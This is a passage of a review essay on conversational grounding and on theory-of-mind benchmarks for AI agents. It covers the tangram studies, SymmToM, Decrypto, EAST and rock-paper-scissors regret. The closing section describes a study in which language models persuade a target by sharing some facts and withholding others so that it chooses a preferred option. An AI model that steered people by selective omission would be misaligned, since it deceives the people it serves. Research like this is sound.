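Clark and Brennan argue that some evidence of understanding needs no separate confirmation. Barbara's "no" shows that she understood the question and also moves the conversation on, and her steady attention shows without words that she is following. If every confirmation needed a spoken confirmation of its own, the generals' problem would return, since "uh huh" can itself be misheard, and no conversation could get past its first sentence.

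The generals would still not be satisfied, because they need certainty. People in conversation aim for the mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. If someone at a party mentions where they live, the listener needs to remember the street if they are going there, but not if the two are just making conversation. Callers to directory enquiries need the exact telephone number, and in a British study they repeated it back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

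Partners can also apply different standards within one task. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment in which people worked out the layout of a bank. A shared place to write things down helped them remember the arguments but not the solutions, probably because they carefully confirmed the solutions anyway and let the arguments pass unless someone objected.

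### Who pays for understanding

Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort holds that people try to minimise the total work that both of them do between the start of a remark and its acceptance. They use it to explain why speakers neither say as little as they can get away with, which would save only their own effort, nor plan every sentence perfectly, which would save only their listeners' effort. Someone who isn't sure of a name may say it with a questioning tone and wait for a nod, because a quick check takes less work than a long description. Speakers also prefer to correct their own mistakes, which usually saves a turn or two.

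The cheapest method depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight features that a medium may have:

- the partners are in the same place;
- they can see each other;
- they can hear each other;
- messages arrive as they are produced;
- both can send at once;
- turns stay in order;
- a partner can look back at earlier messages;
- the sender can revise a message before sending it.

Face-to-face conversation has only the first six, while email has only the last two. These differences affect how much effort it takes to plan, produce, receive and understand a message, start a conversation, time a reply, change speakers, point at things and repair mistakes. They also affect how disruptive delays and mistakes are. A well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort in speech, but typing it may interrupt the other person. Clarifying an email can take a day, so it makes sense to reread it before sending.

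People who can see the same thing also need to say much less. In the studies that Poelitz and colleagues review, pairs who could no longer see a shared workspace confirmed things more often and described them in more detail. Seeing the work was often more useful than seeing the partner's face.

Typed chat with an AI model lets both sides reread earlier messages and lets the user revise a message before sending it. It also changes how the effort of communicating is divided. A model writes so fast that the effort of writing doesn't limit the length of its messages, but the user still has to read them. The model therefore has to account for the reader's effort in some other way.

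### From forty-one words to eight

The best-known demonstration of grounding is a reference game with tangrams, which are abstract figures made from a few geometric shapes. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), *Referring as a collaborative process*, two students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the figures in a particular order, and both could talk freely. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time. The task took about 25 minutes, and only 2% of the placements were wrong.

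In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns for each figure. By the sixth, they needed 8 words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

The matchers helped create the names. In the first round, they asked for more description on 36% of placements, offered a detail for the director to confirm on 37%, and replaced the director's description on 10%. When one director talked about a person carrying something like an upside-down hat, the matcher asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used the matcher's description in the next round. By the sixth round, all three kinds of help had almost disappeared. The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says something like "okay", rose from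 18% of placements to 84%.

Directors used fewer words later in a round partly because fewer figures were left to choose from. On the first round, descriptions became about 4.6 words shorter with each position filled. On the sixth, they became only 0.4 words shorter, although the choice narrowed just as quickly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by then the pairs had agreed on names that worked whichever other figures remained.

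Eight pairs is a small sample, and the experiment had no control for practice or boredom. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, had 151 pairs play a typed version with ten tangrams. Five tangrams were the target in every block, and the other five were each the target only once. Pairs became faster, became more accurate and used fewer words mainly for the repeated tangrams, so shared history mattered, not just time on the task.

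Ji and colleagues also had everyone describe 20 other tangrams alone, before and after the game. Partners' descriptions became slightly more alike, even though they had never discussed these figures. They had apparently learned something about how each other saw the shapes, as well as particular names. The increase was small, and the statistical evidence was mixed on whether it was larger for shapes resembling the repeated ones.

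### Conceptual pacts

One pair in the tangram experiment saw a ballerina in the figure that another pair called an ice skater. Both names worked because each pair had agreed on a way of seeing the figure. In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called such temporary agreements conceptual pacts. In their experiments, a director who had to distinguish one shoe from several others might call it "the loafer". Directors tended to keep saying "loafer" even when it was the only shoe and "the shoe" would have been enough. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "the shoe".

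Speakers keep using "loafer" even when a briefer name would do, so they aren't only trying to be brief. A change of partner affects which name they use, so they aren't only repeating what they said before either. Ji and colleagues cite later studies that also found that speakers tend to keep using a name and that the name is specific to a particular partnership. A pact to use a name is less binding than the word "pact" suggests, though, because people drop the name without discussion when the goals of the task change.

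### How much mind-reading does this take?

To keep a pact with a listener, a speaker seems to need a record of what that listener knows. Psychologists disagree about how much reasoning about other minds this requires. Clark and his colleagues argued that speakers choose their words for a particular listener and rely on what the two of them share. In the fullest version of this account, each partner would model the other's model of them, and so on, but Clark and Marshall's three conditions were meant to make most of that modelling unnecessary.

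Boaz Keysar argues that people start from their own point of view and correct themselves later if they have to. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, two people sat on either side of a set of shelves. One, the director, asked the other, the matcher, for objects, but couldn't see into some of the compartments. The director might ask for "the small candle" when the matcher could see three candles, the smallest of them hidden from the director. The director must have meant one of the other two, but matchers often looked at the hidden candle first and sometimes reached for it. Poelitz and colleagues cite experiments in which speakers made a similar mistake and overestimated how much their listeners knew.

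Keysar also objected to much of the evidence for common ground. In *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), he argues that an experiment has to keep the information the same and vary only whether the partners share it. The tangram experiment doesn't meet this standard, because by the sixth round the matcher knows everything the director knows about "the ice skater". A director would use that name whether they were tracking the matcher's knowledge or just repeating what had worked last time.

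Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed an even simpler mechanism in 2004. Hearing a word or sentence structure makes people more likely to use it themselves, an effect called priming. Pickering and Garrod argue that this copying happens at every level of language, and that agreement at one level encourages agreement at the others, until both partners picture the situation in much the same way. Neither partner needs a separate model of the other, and they have to reason about what the other knows mainly when the automatic process fails.

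An experiment by Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan (2003) comes close to meeting Keysar's standard. A listener and a speaker settled on a name for an object. Later, either the same speaker or a newcomer used the old name or a new one. Listeners took longer to find the object when their original partner used the new name than when a newcomer did. They had the same memories in both cases, so priming alone can't explain the delay. But when the newcomer used the old name, listeners found the object just as quickly as when their partner used it, which is what priming would predict.

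Listeners connect names with partners, but they may do this just by remembering who uses which name, without thinking "she knows that I know that she knows". The evidence fits the view that people mostly rely on memory and habit, and reason about each other when they hit a problem, much as van der Meulen and colleagues found for social life in general. This works well only if the partners can repair the resulting mistakes.

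### What any partner has to do

Whatever the mechanism, anyone who wants to build common ground has to do five things:

- Keep a record of what the two have said, seen and done together, including the names they settled on.
- Tie that record to this partner, because someone new won't know what "the ice skater" means.
- Give evidence of understanding and look for it in return, with more care when a mistake would cost more.
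- Repair misunderstandings early, before later remarks build on them.
- Weigh the cost of words to both sides, including the time it takes to read them.

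## How can a task be built in which every agent must model the others?

To make theory of mind necessary, a researcher has to design the task so that every agent does worse when it ignores what the others know. If two agents can both see everything, or if one gives orders and the other obeys, a good memory and a sensible routine may be enough for them to work together without modelling each other.

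SymmToM, a simple computer game from 2022, is an attempt at this. Sclar and colleagues built it to go with their definition of symmetric theory of mind, which has four conditions:

1. All agents have the same action space, meaning the same set of possible actions. This rules out a speaker who never listens.
2. All agents have imperfect information. An agent that could see the whole state of the game would have nothing to work out.
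3. Every agent can observe something of every other agent, though not necessarily on every turn. Otherwise it would have nothing to base its guesses on.
4. Agents do better by seeking information, and doing this as well as possible takes theory of mind. An agent that keeps track only of its own knowledge must not be able to match the best possible play.

Agents therefore have to see enough of each other to make a good guess, but too little to be sure.

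### Talking within earshot

In SymmToM, three or four agents move around a square grid, 6 or 12 cells wide, and try to collect pieces of information. The pieces are numbered tokens, and each agent starts with an equal share. On every turn, an agent can move one cell or stay put, and can say one piece it knows. Only agents in the surrounding eight cells hear it. Agents can see the whole grid, so one agent can see that two others are standing together, and have probably talked, without knowing what they said.

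An agent earns a point for each new piece of information it hears, and a point for each listener who learns something new from it. With only these rewards, the best plan would be to meet in one spot and recite everything, so Sclar and colleagues gave each agent its own recharge base, a single cell. An agent that steps on its base with all the pieces gets a bonus and forgets everything except the pieces it started with. The bonus is (n − 1) × c points for n agents and c pieces, or 12 points with three agents and six pieces. The agent then has to start collecting again, and the others have to realise that it has forgotten.

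An agent has to work out who has any piece it lacks and which of its own pieces its neighbours lack. Both take first-order theory of mind. Guessing what two distant agents told each other can take second-order theory of mind, because each chose its words based on what it thought the other knew.

### Who knows what

Sclar and colleagues gave some of their agents a table for keeping track of this, called K. It has a row for each piece and a column for each agent. The entry K_ij is 1 if the owner of the table believes that agent j knows piece i, and 0 otherwise. The owner updates every entry on every turn:

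new K_ij = (F_ij or S_ij or old K_ij) and not (B_j and E_j)

Here F_ij means that agent j started with piece i. In these experiments, all the agents know who started with which piece. S_ij means that agent j has just learned piece i. B_j means that agent j is on its base, and E_j means that agent j has all the pieces and so can use the base.

The difficult part is S, which combines three kinds of evidence:

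- When the owner says something, everyone in its earshot now knows it.
- When the owner hears another agent say something, everyone in that speaker's earshot now knows it, even if they are too far away for the owner to hear them.
- When agents out of the owner's earshot stand together, they may have told each other something, and the owner has to guess what.

One turn is enough to show all three. Red, blue and green are standing in a row, so blue can hear both of the others, but red and green can't hear each other. Red starts with piece 1, blue with piece 2 and green with piece 3. Nobody moves, and each says the one piece it has. Red's table changes like this:

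| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| Piece 2 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Piece 3 | 0 | 0 → ? | 1 |

Red said piece 1 next to blue, so blue has it now. Red heard blue say piece 2, so red has that piece, and green must have it too because green is also next to blue. Green told blue piece 3, but red couldn't hear this, so red's entry for whether blue has piece 3 depends on which of three versions of the model red uses. In the conservative version, red counts only what it heard and leaves the entry at 0. In the greedy version, red assumes that speakers it couldn't hear said whatever would earn them the most on that turn, which here is piece 3, so it enters a 1. In the estimating version, red enters a probability, using a small neural network that learns to predict what others say.

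Blue now has all three pieces, so greedy red can expect blue to head for its base. When blue gets there, red clears blue's column. (F restores piece 2 on the next turn, because blue started with it.) Red can then earn a point by telling blue piece 1 again. Conservative red also sees blue step on the base, but believes that blue was one piece short, so it leaves the column alone and has no reason to repeat piece 1. One remark that red didn't hear has led to a second mistake several turns later. The greedy version also makes mistakes when the other agents play badly, as they all do early in training.

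All three versions are only first-order. K records what the others know, but not what they think anyone else knows.

### What the scores show

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things out and gradually does more of whatever earns reward. Sclar and colleagues compared the three tailored models with four other players:

- The plain learner remembers nothing from before the last turn, not even which pieces it has heard.
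- The recurrent learner has a general-purpose memory.
- The informed agent receives the true K on every turn, so it has nothing to infer.
- The hand-written rule doesn't learn. It goes to the centre of the grid and recites its pieces in rotation until it has the full set, then walks to its base and comes back.

Each learning agent had nine training runs, with different random seeds, in each of the 12 settings. The table gives the average reward per agent. "Best tailored" is whichever of the three tailored models did best in that setting.

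| Agents | Grid width | Pieces | Plain | Recurrent | Best tailored | Informed | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 19 | 26 | 48 | 53 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 34 | 41 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 39 | 42 | 52 | 56 | 37 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 33 | 24 | 61 | 40 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 14 | 41 | 71 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 34 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
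| 4 | 6 | 8 | 22 | 20 | 31 | 47 | 74 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 26 | 32 | 74 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 17 | 32 | 34 | 55 | 59 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 15 | 17 | 28 | 33 | 86 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 33 | 99 |

The informed agent beat the plain learner by 127% on average, and the best tailored model beat the recurrent learner by 42%. Sclar and colleagues conclude that agents do significantly better when they model others' minds. They also conclude that such modelling is still an open problem, because the tailored models fell short of the informed agent. Cuzzolin repeats the first conclusion in the 2026 survey.

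The 127% figure doesn't measure theory of mind alone, because the plain learner doesn't even keep track of its own knowledge. The 42% figure is fairer, since both sides have a memory. It somewhat overstates the tailored models' advantage by taking the best of the three each time, but the greedy version alone was about 39% ahead of the recurrent learner. The conservative version was about 34% ahead, even though it makes no guesses about unheard conversations. So most of the benefit came from keeping good records of what an agent had heard, and little from working out what it hadn't heard. The estimating version, which could in principle handle uncertainty best, did about 6% worse than the recurrent learner.

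A bigger problem with the conclusion about the informed agent is that the hand-written rule beat that agent in nine of the 12 settings. These included all eight with more pieces than agents, where the rule did 92% better on average. With three agents, a width of 12 and six pieces, the greedy model also beat the informed agent, by 61 to 40, although the greedy model's results varied widely between training runs. An agent that has to guess can't know more than one that receives the truth, so the informed agent must have used its knowledge badly.

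Much of the shortfall is therefore in planning. In the largest setting, the best tailored model scored 16, the informed agent 33 and the hand-written rule 99. Complete knowledge of the other minds added 17 points, and the remaining 66-point gap must have come from other things, such as choosing where to go. In the setting with three agents, width 6 and six pieces, knowledge accounts for 22 points and everything else for only 5. How much SymmToM tests theory of mind thus depends heavily on the size of the game.

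Sclar and colleagues also put single agents into staged scenes with a known best move, and the informed agent failed some of these too. In one scene, an agent has to go one way if it remembers hearing a certain piece of information and the other way if not. On the small grid, the informed agent went the wrong way every time, towards a partner who could give it some reward but not the most. In another scene, meant to test second-order theory of mind, the agent has to anticipate where a partner is going. The informed agent succeeded in 76% of trials, but the plain learner, which had no memory and no model of other agents, succeeded in 74%, so passing that test is weak evidence of theory of mind. Failures in the other scenes may also be weak evidence that an agent lacks it, because most of the scenes froze the partners in place. The agents had never met frozen partners in training, and may have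 taken the stillness as a sign that the partner would not interact.

The success of the hand-written rule also raises a question about the fourth condition. The rule tracks only the agent's own knowledge, so if it were the best possible strategy, SymmToM wouldn't require theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues don't claim that it is the best, and nobody has shown it. But in the eight settings with more pieces than agents, only one learned agent beat the rule, by three points. The rule works because everyone follows it, so each agent can count on finding the others in the centre without modelling what they know.

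One way to remove this convenience is to pair agents that trained separately, so that they can't rely on routines they developed together. Researchers have done this for years with the card game Hanabi, but the best agents now cooperate almost perfectly with partners they haven't trained with. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a new test using another cooperative game, built around tracking beliefs.

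No people played SymmToM in these experiments. Sclar and colleagues expect people would settle on something like the hand-written rule, because the game requires keeping track of more than they can remember. They suggest letting players take notes.

### Hints that only a partner should understand

The SymmToM agents were tiny neural networks that had learned only the game. Other researchers have since put language models, which start with broad knowledge and the ability to talk, into similar situations. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling) uses groups of up to four agents that move and communicate, and *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues) sets 300 tasks in a simulated household.

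Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, went the other way and removed the moving around altogether. Decrypto is a board game that needs only words. It has three roles, which they call Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice and Bob are a team and share four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Each turn goes like this:

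1. Alice draws a secret code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4.
2. She gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff".
3. Bob and Eve each guess the code. Bob knows the keywords, but Eve doesn't.
4. Everyone sees the code and both guesses.

Eve wins if she cracks two codes or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if neither happens in eight turns. Alice's hints have to be clear enough for Bob but not for Eve, and this gets harder as Eve sees more of them. If Alice has already used "lightning" and "Zeus" for digit 3, Eve will recognise any hint about storms as pointing to the same digit.

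Bob also has to think about Eve, even though he never has to hide anything from her. Lupu and colleagues show this with a standard model of how speakers choose their words. For each possible code, Bob's confidence should be proportional to

L^(λβ) × (1 − E)^(λε)

where L is the probability of the code going by the literal meaning of the hints, and E is the probability that Eve would guess that code. λ is how carefully Alice chooses her hints, and β and ε are how much a misunderstanding and an interception would cost the team on this turn.

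Suppose the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". Stars run on nuclear fusion, but fusion is also a kind of jazz, so 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 fit equally well and L is 0.5 for both. Suppose also that, because of earlier hints about jazz, Eve has a 60% chance of guessing 2-3-4 and a 10% chance of guessing 1-3-4. If λ, β and ε are all 1, Bob's weights are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for 2-3-4 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for 1-3-4, so he should be about 69% confident in 1-3-4. If Alice had meant jazz, she would probably have avoided a word that Eve would connect with it. Bob is reasoning about what Alice thinks Eve believes, which is second-order theory of mind. He can stop doing this on the last turn if Eve hasn't cracked any codes, because one interception can no longer lose the game and ε is 0.

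Lupu and colleagues compared language models with two simple programs based on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. A program playing Alice picks a hint at random from the 16 nouns closest to the keyword, and a program playing Bob picks the keyword closest to the hint. When the same program plays both roles, Bob never misinterprets Alice's hint. Pairing the two different programs also works well with 16 nouns, but it mostly fails when Alice can choose from more than 128, because the programs rank nouns differently. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest noun to "fire" in one program but isn't among the closest 1,000 in the other.

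These programs outlasted all the language models in the main comparison, which were GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Two copies of the same program seem not to need theory of mind, although Lupu and colleagues describe them as having perfect theory of mind. Neither copy represents the other, and they succeed only because they are identical. They have a shared routine, like the agents that always meet in the centre of the grid.

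When language models filled all the roles, Eve won the great majority of games, because the models were much better at cracking codes than at giving hints.

### Replaying ten human games

People did better against Eve. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which people played both Alice and Bob, with Llama 3.1 70B as a live Eve. They then replayed the games with a model in Bob's place, keeping the hints and Eve's guesses the same. A team can have at most two misunderstandings per game, or 20 across the ten games.

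| Who played Bob | Misunderstandings | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (original games) | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.7 |
| Word-embedding programs | 20 | 0% | 2.7–3.1 |

The word-embedding programs were the best partners for each other but the worst for people. Some language models struggled as Bob but did well as Eve, the eavesdropper. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 replaced Llama in that role, the human teams' win rate fell to 20%.

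Lupu and colleagues call this human-AI coordination, but in a replay only the model can adapt to its partner. The human Alice saw her human partner's guesses after every turn and could adjust her next hints to suit him. When a model takes his place and guesses wrong, the recorded Alice still gives the hints she gave him. The model is much like Schober and Clark's overhearers, who had to follow descriptions that a director was adapting to someone else. It may have done better with a live partner who noticed its mistakes. In the only live games with people, the AI was the opponent. Ten games is also very few, and Lupu and colleagues don't present their players as representative.

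One test paused games between models to ask about beliefs. Eve, the interceptor, guessed the keywords, learned the real ones, and then had to say what she had thought before and what a second interceptor would think. Most models gave an answer other than the real keywords, which was enough to pass the easier version. The harder version required the same answer as Eve's original guess, and no model managed this more than 10% of the time. This standard seems unreasonable for the question about a second interceptor. The test imitates one in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box. Anyone who sees the closed box will expect sweets, but two interceptors with the same few hints could sensibly guess different words.

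The other test is more convincing. After giving hints, Alice had to predict Eve's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would guess the code, but she did so about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess at random among 24 codes. Telling the models that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference.

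The ICML 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* still emphasises that newer reasoning models did worse on these tests than older ones. On the prediction test, whether they did worse depends on the measure. Llama made the most realistic estimate of how often Eve would succeed, but was less accurate than the others at predicting her guess. Accuracy is probably the worse measure, because a model that always predicts the correct code will be right about half the time without considering Eve's position. The "newer" models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both long superseded.

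### Choosing the same word without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing the option that stands out, called a Schelling point or focal point (recounted in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026). What stands out to two players can depend on what they know about each other. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues used this to build a very small test called EAST in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026).

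Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they pick the same word. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected answer depends on who knows what:

- If both know each other's profession, they should pick "stitches", which has to do with both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but not the other way round, they should pick "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to choose anything else, and the tailor should realise this.
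- If neither knows the other's profession, they should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

Each player also learns from the instructions some of what the other knows. Rocca and colleagues call this common knowledge, but it covers only one or two levels of what one player knows about the other's knowledge. The surgeon learns that the tailor knows who they are, but not whether the tailor knows that the surgeon is uninformed. This probably matters little, since "scalpel" is the surgeon's best choice either way.

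Fourteen models played 90 games each, covering ten pairs of professions, the three states of knowledge and three wordings of the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only large frontier model among them, chose the expected word nearly every time when both players knew everything and when only one did. It struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew. The other models were mostly small, with 1 to 31 billion parameters. Most of them reached the expected word in fewer than half of the games when both players knew everything, and usually in 20–30% when only one did. When neither did, they usually reached it in 10–30% of games with the most helpful instructions and almost never with the others. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word about 6% of the time.

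When only the tailor knew, errors usually came from the tailor, who picked "fabric" or "stitches" as though the surgeon knew too. When neither knew, players mostly chose the word that matched their own profession. In some failed games, the model correctly tracked what both players knew in its written reasoning but still chose badly.

These results measure agreement with Rocca and colleagues' idea of what should stand out, and "bicycle" isn't the only sensible choice. A tailor who sees "scalpel" in the list might guess that the other player works in medicine, and choose "stitches". If a surgeon reasoned the same way, the two would win the game, but their match would count as accidental. Data from human players would help, but no people have played yet. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best player, also wrote the ten scenarios, so it was working with its own word associations. It judged the written reasoning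 as well.

Each model played only with a copy of itself, which makes the task easier, as it did for the word-embedding programs. The same word is likely to stand out to both copies, whether or not either reasons about the other. Rocca and colleagues plan to test pairs of different models, then pairs of a person and a model.

### Which conditions each game meets

| Condition | SymmToM | Decrypto | EAST |
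|---|---|---|---|
| Same action space | Yes | No, Alice gives hints and the others guess | Yes |
| Imperfect information for all | Yes | Not for Alice, who knows the keywords and the code | Only when neither knows the other's profession |
| Observation of others | Yes, everyone sees the whole grid | Yes, hints and guesses are public | No, players never see each other act |
| Information-seeking that needs theory of mind | Intended, but a rule without it scores very well | In part: Eve seeks information, and the best hints and guesses need theory of mind | No, there is nothing to seek, though two of the three situations call for theory of mind |

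EAST could meet the third condition if the same players chose repeatedly and saw each other's earlier choices, as the agents in *Theory of Scene* do.

SymmToM comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but it also requires the most planning. Its informed agent made it possible to see how much of the difficulty was planning, and neither of the language-model games has an equivalent. Decrypto could add one by showing Alice, before she settles on her hints, what Eve would guess for each set she is considering. If Alice still gave hints that Eve could crack, her difficulty would be in finding good hints, not in understanding Eve.

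## Does a model that answers well about minds also act well with a partner?

A model playing Alice in Decrypto could predict Eve's guesses perfectly and still lose if it couldn't think of better hints. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict what another agent will do literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour well to that agent functional theory of mind. People who can predict a partner usually use the prediction when they act, so psychologists have had little reason to measure the two separately. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't assume the same of language models, and they call most benchmarks "broken" because these measure only prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the difference between predicting and adapting as a knowing-doing gap.

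Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by how far an agent's predictions are from what its partner does. In their experiments this is just the percentage of moves it predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward an agent misses by not giving the best possible reply to this particular partner. Over T rounds,

regret = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

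where r is what the agent earned in a round and r* is what the best reply would have earned.

### Predicting rock and not playing paper

Suppose a partner plays rock in all 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so playing paper every time earns 100 points. A model that plays each move a third of the time wins, ties and loses equally often, so it ends with 0 points, a regret of 1 point per round.

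Now suppose the same model correctly predicts rock in 97 of the rounds. If it played the winning reply to each prediction, it would win those 97. In each of the other three, it would either predict paper, play scissors and lose, or predict scissors, play rock and tie. It would finish with 94 to 97 points, a regret of only 0.03 to 0.06 per round.

Something close to this happened when Riemer and colleagues paired language models dating from 2023 to early 2025 with a program that repeated one randomly chosen move for 100 rounds.

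| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In rock-paper-scissors, an even mix of moves is a sensible way to play a clever stranger because no opponent can exploit it, but it works poorly against someone who has just played rock fifty times because it ignores the pattern. Some researchers think AI agents should always aim for safe strategies like the even mix. Riemer and colleagues accept this argument for closed systems in which every agent is an AI, but not for agents that deal with people, who rarely play perfectly.

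The high prediction scores are weak evidence of reasoning about the partner, because the models may have been just continuing a pattern. Continuing a text that goes "rock, rock, rock" is very close to what language models learn to do in training, and the simple program predicts just as well by counting. The plain versions of Llama 2 predicted better than the chat versions but played worse, which fits this explanation.

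Even when Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to play, its regret was still 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising reward. The simple program did better without being told. When the researchers removed the record of earlier rounds and left only the partner's next move and the payoffs, Llama 3's regret was 1.28, which is worse than playing at random. It apparently relied on seeing which moves had paid off before, and couldn't reliably work out the winning reply from the rules. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, which often failed to choose the action that their own beliefs implied, partly because they preferred certain letters as labels for the actions.

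The DeepSeek model, by contrast, played better than its own predictions would have allowed, and slightly better than the simple program. It lost this advantage when the partner copied the model's previous move instead of repeating its own, and its regret in rock, paper, scissors rose to 0.91. It did even worse with a copying partner in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. There it correctly predicted 89% of the partner's moves, but its regret was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

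Functional theory of mind, as Riemer and colleagues define it, therefore also covers behaviour that doesn't depend on understanding a partner. The simple program learns by trial and error which reply works best, and it does very well by this measure. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether an agent adapts, not how. That is reasonable for someone choosing an assistant, but low regret doesn't show that the agent has modelled its partner.

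They also suggest a test of whether a task requires adapting to a partner. The test plays the best reply to one partner against another partner chosen at random and measures the regret. In rock-paper-scissors, paper has a regret of 0 against rock, 1 against paper and 2 against scissors, an average of 1 per round. A task in which one routine works with everybody would score 0.

### Better test scores, much the same conversations

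If models do use their literal theory of mind when they act, then raising their scores on story tests should make them better to talk to. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tried this with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They used four methods that other researchers had developed for story tests:

- a prompt telling the model to anticipate the user's needs and next questions;
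- a prompt telling it to consider what the user already knows and wants;
- further training on example answers to belief stories;
- reinforcement learning on such stories, for Llama only.

In simulated conversations about maths, physics, moral questions, code and document editing, no method produced a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the question-answering tasks was 83.2% before and between 82.6% and 83.4% afterwards. The methods did slightly better in simulated counselling, where the two prompts raised GPT-4o's overall rating from 7.37 to 7.58. But both kinds of training lowered Llama's ratings for ethics, by up to 0.40.

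Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people, who each chose a topic that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, the participant ranked anonymous replies from all the versions of one model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. The average ranks hardly differed, and the differences were not statistically significant for either model. Ranks ran from 2.43 to 2.56 out of four for GPT-4o, with the unmodified model at 2.53, and from 2.88 to 3.09 out of five for Llama, with the unmodified model last.

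This is weaker evidence against story tests than it seems, because most of the methods hardly improved the story scores either. GPT-4o went from 49% to between 51% and 52% on one test, and the prompt about the user's perspective slightly lowered both models' scores on another. A gain of two or three points is unlikely to make conversations much better.

The exception is Llama after reinforcement learning, which rose from 61% to 81% on one of the tests. Participants ranked its reply first 11% of the time, compared with 19% for the unmodified Llama. This is the study's best evidence that a large gain on story tests can be useless to a user, though the training may also have done damage that cancelled out a benefit.

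The ranking method also made it hard to detect any benefit from a better model of the user. Every version replied to the same conversation, which consisted mostly of other versions' replies, so none had to deal with the consequences of its own earlier misunderstandings. No people took part in the coding and maths tasks, where keeping track of what the user knows might matter most.

### Getting the information out of the partner

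A story test gives the model everything it needs to work out a belief, but with a partner the model may have to ask. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that separates these cases. A persuader chats with a target, who has to choose one of three policy proposals, A, B or C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target knows five and at first prefers C.

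The target chooses A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn two others. With all the facts it would choose B, so the persuader can't just tell it everything. For example, if the target likes fast development and safety, the persuader might mention that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, while keeping quiet about B's advantages. Which two facts to share depends on what the target wants and already knows. The persuader can see this on the screen in the revealed condition but has to find it out in the hidden condition.

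Someone who disclosed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would succeed with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then disclosing both useful ones. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six disclosures.

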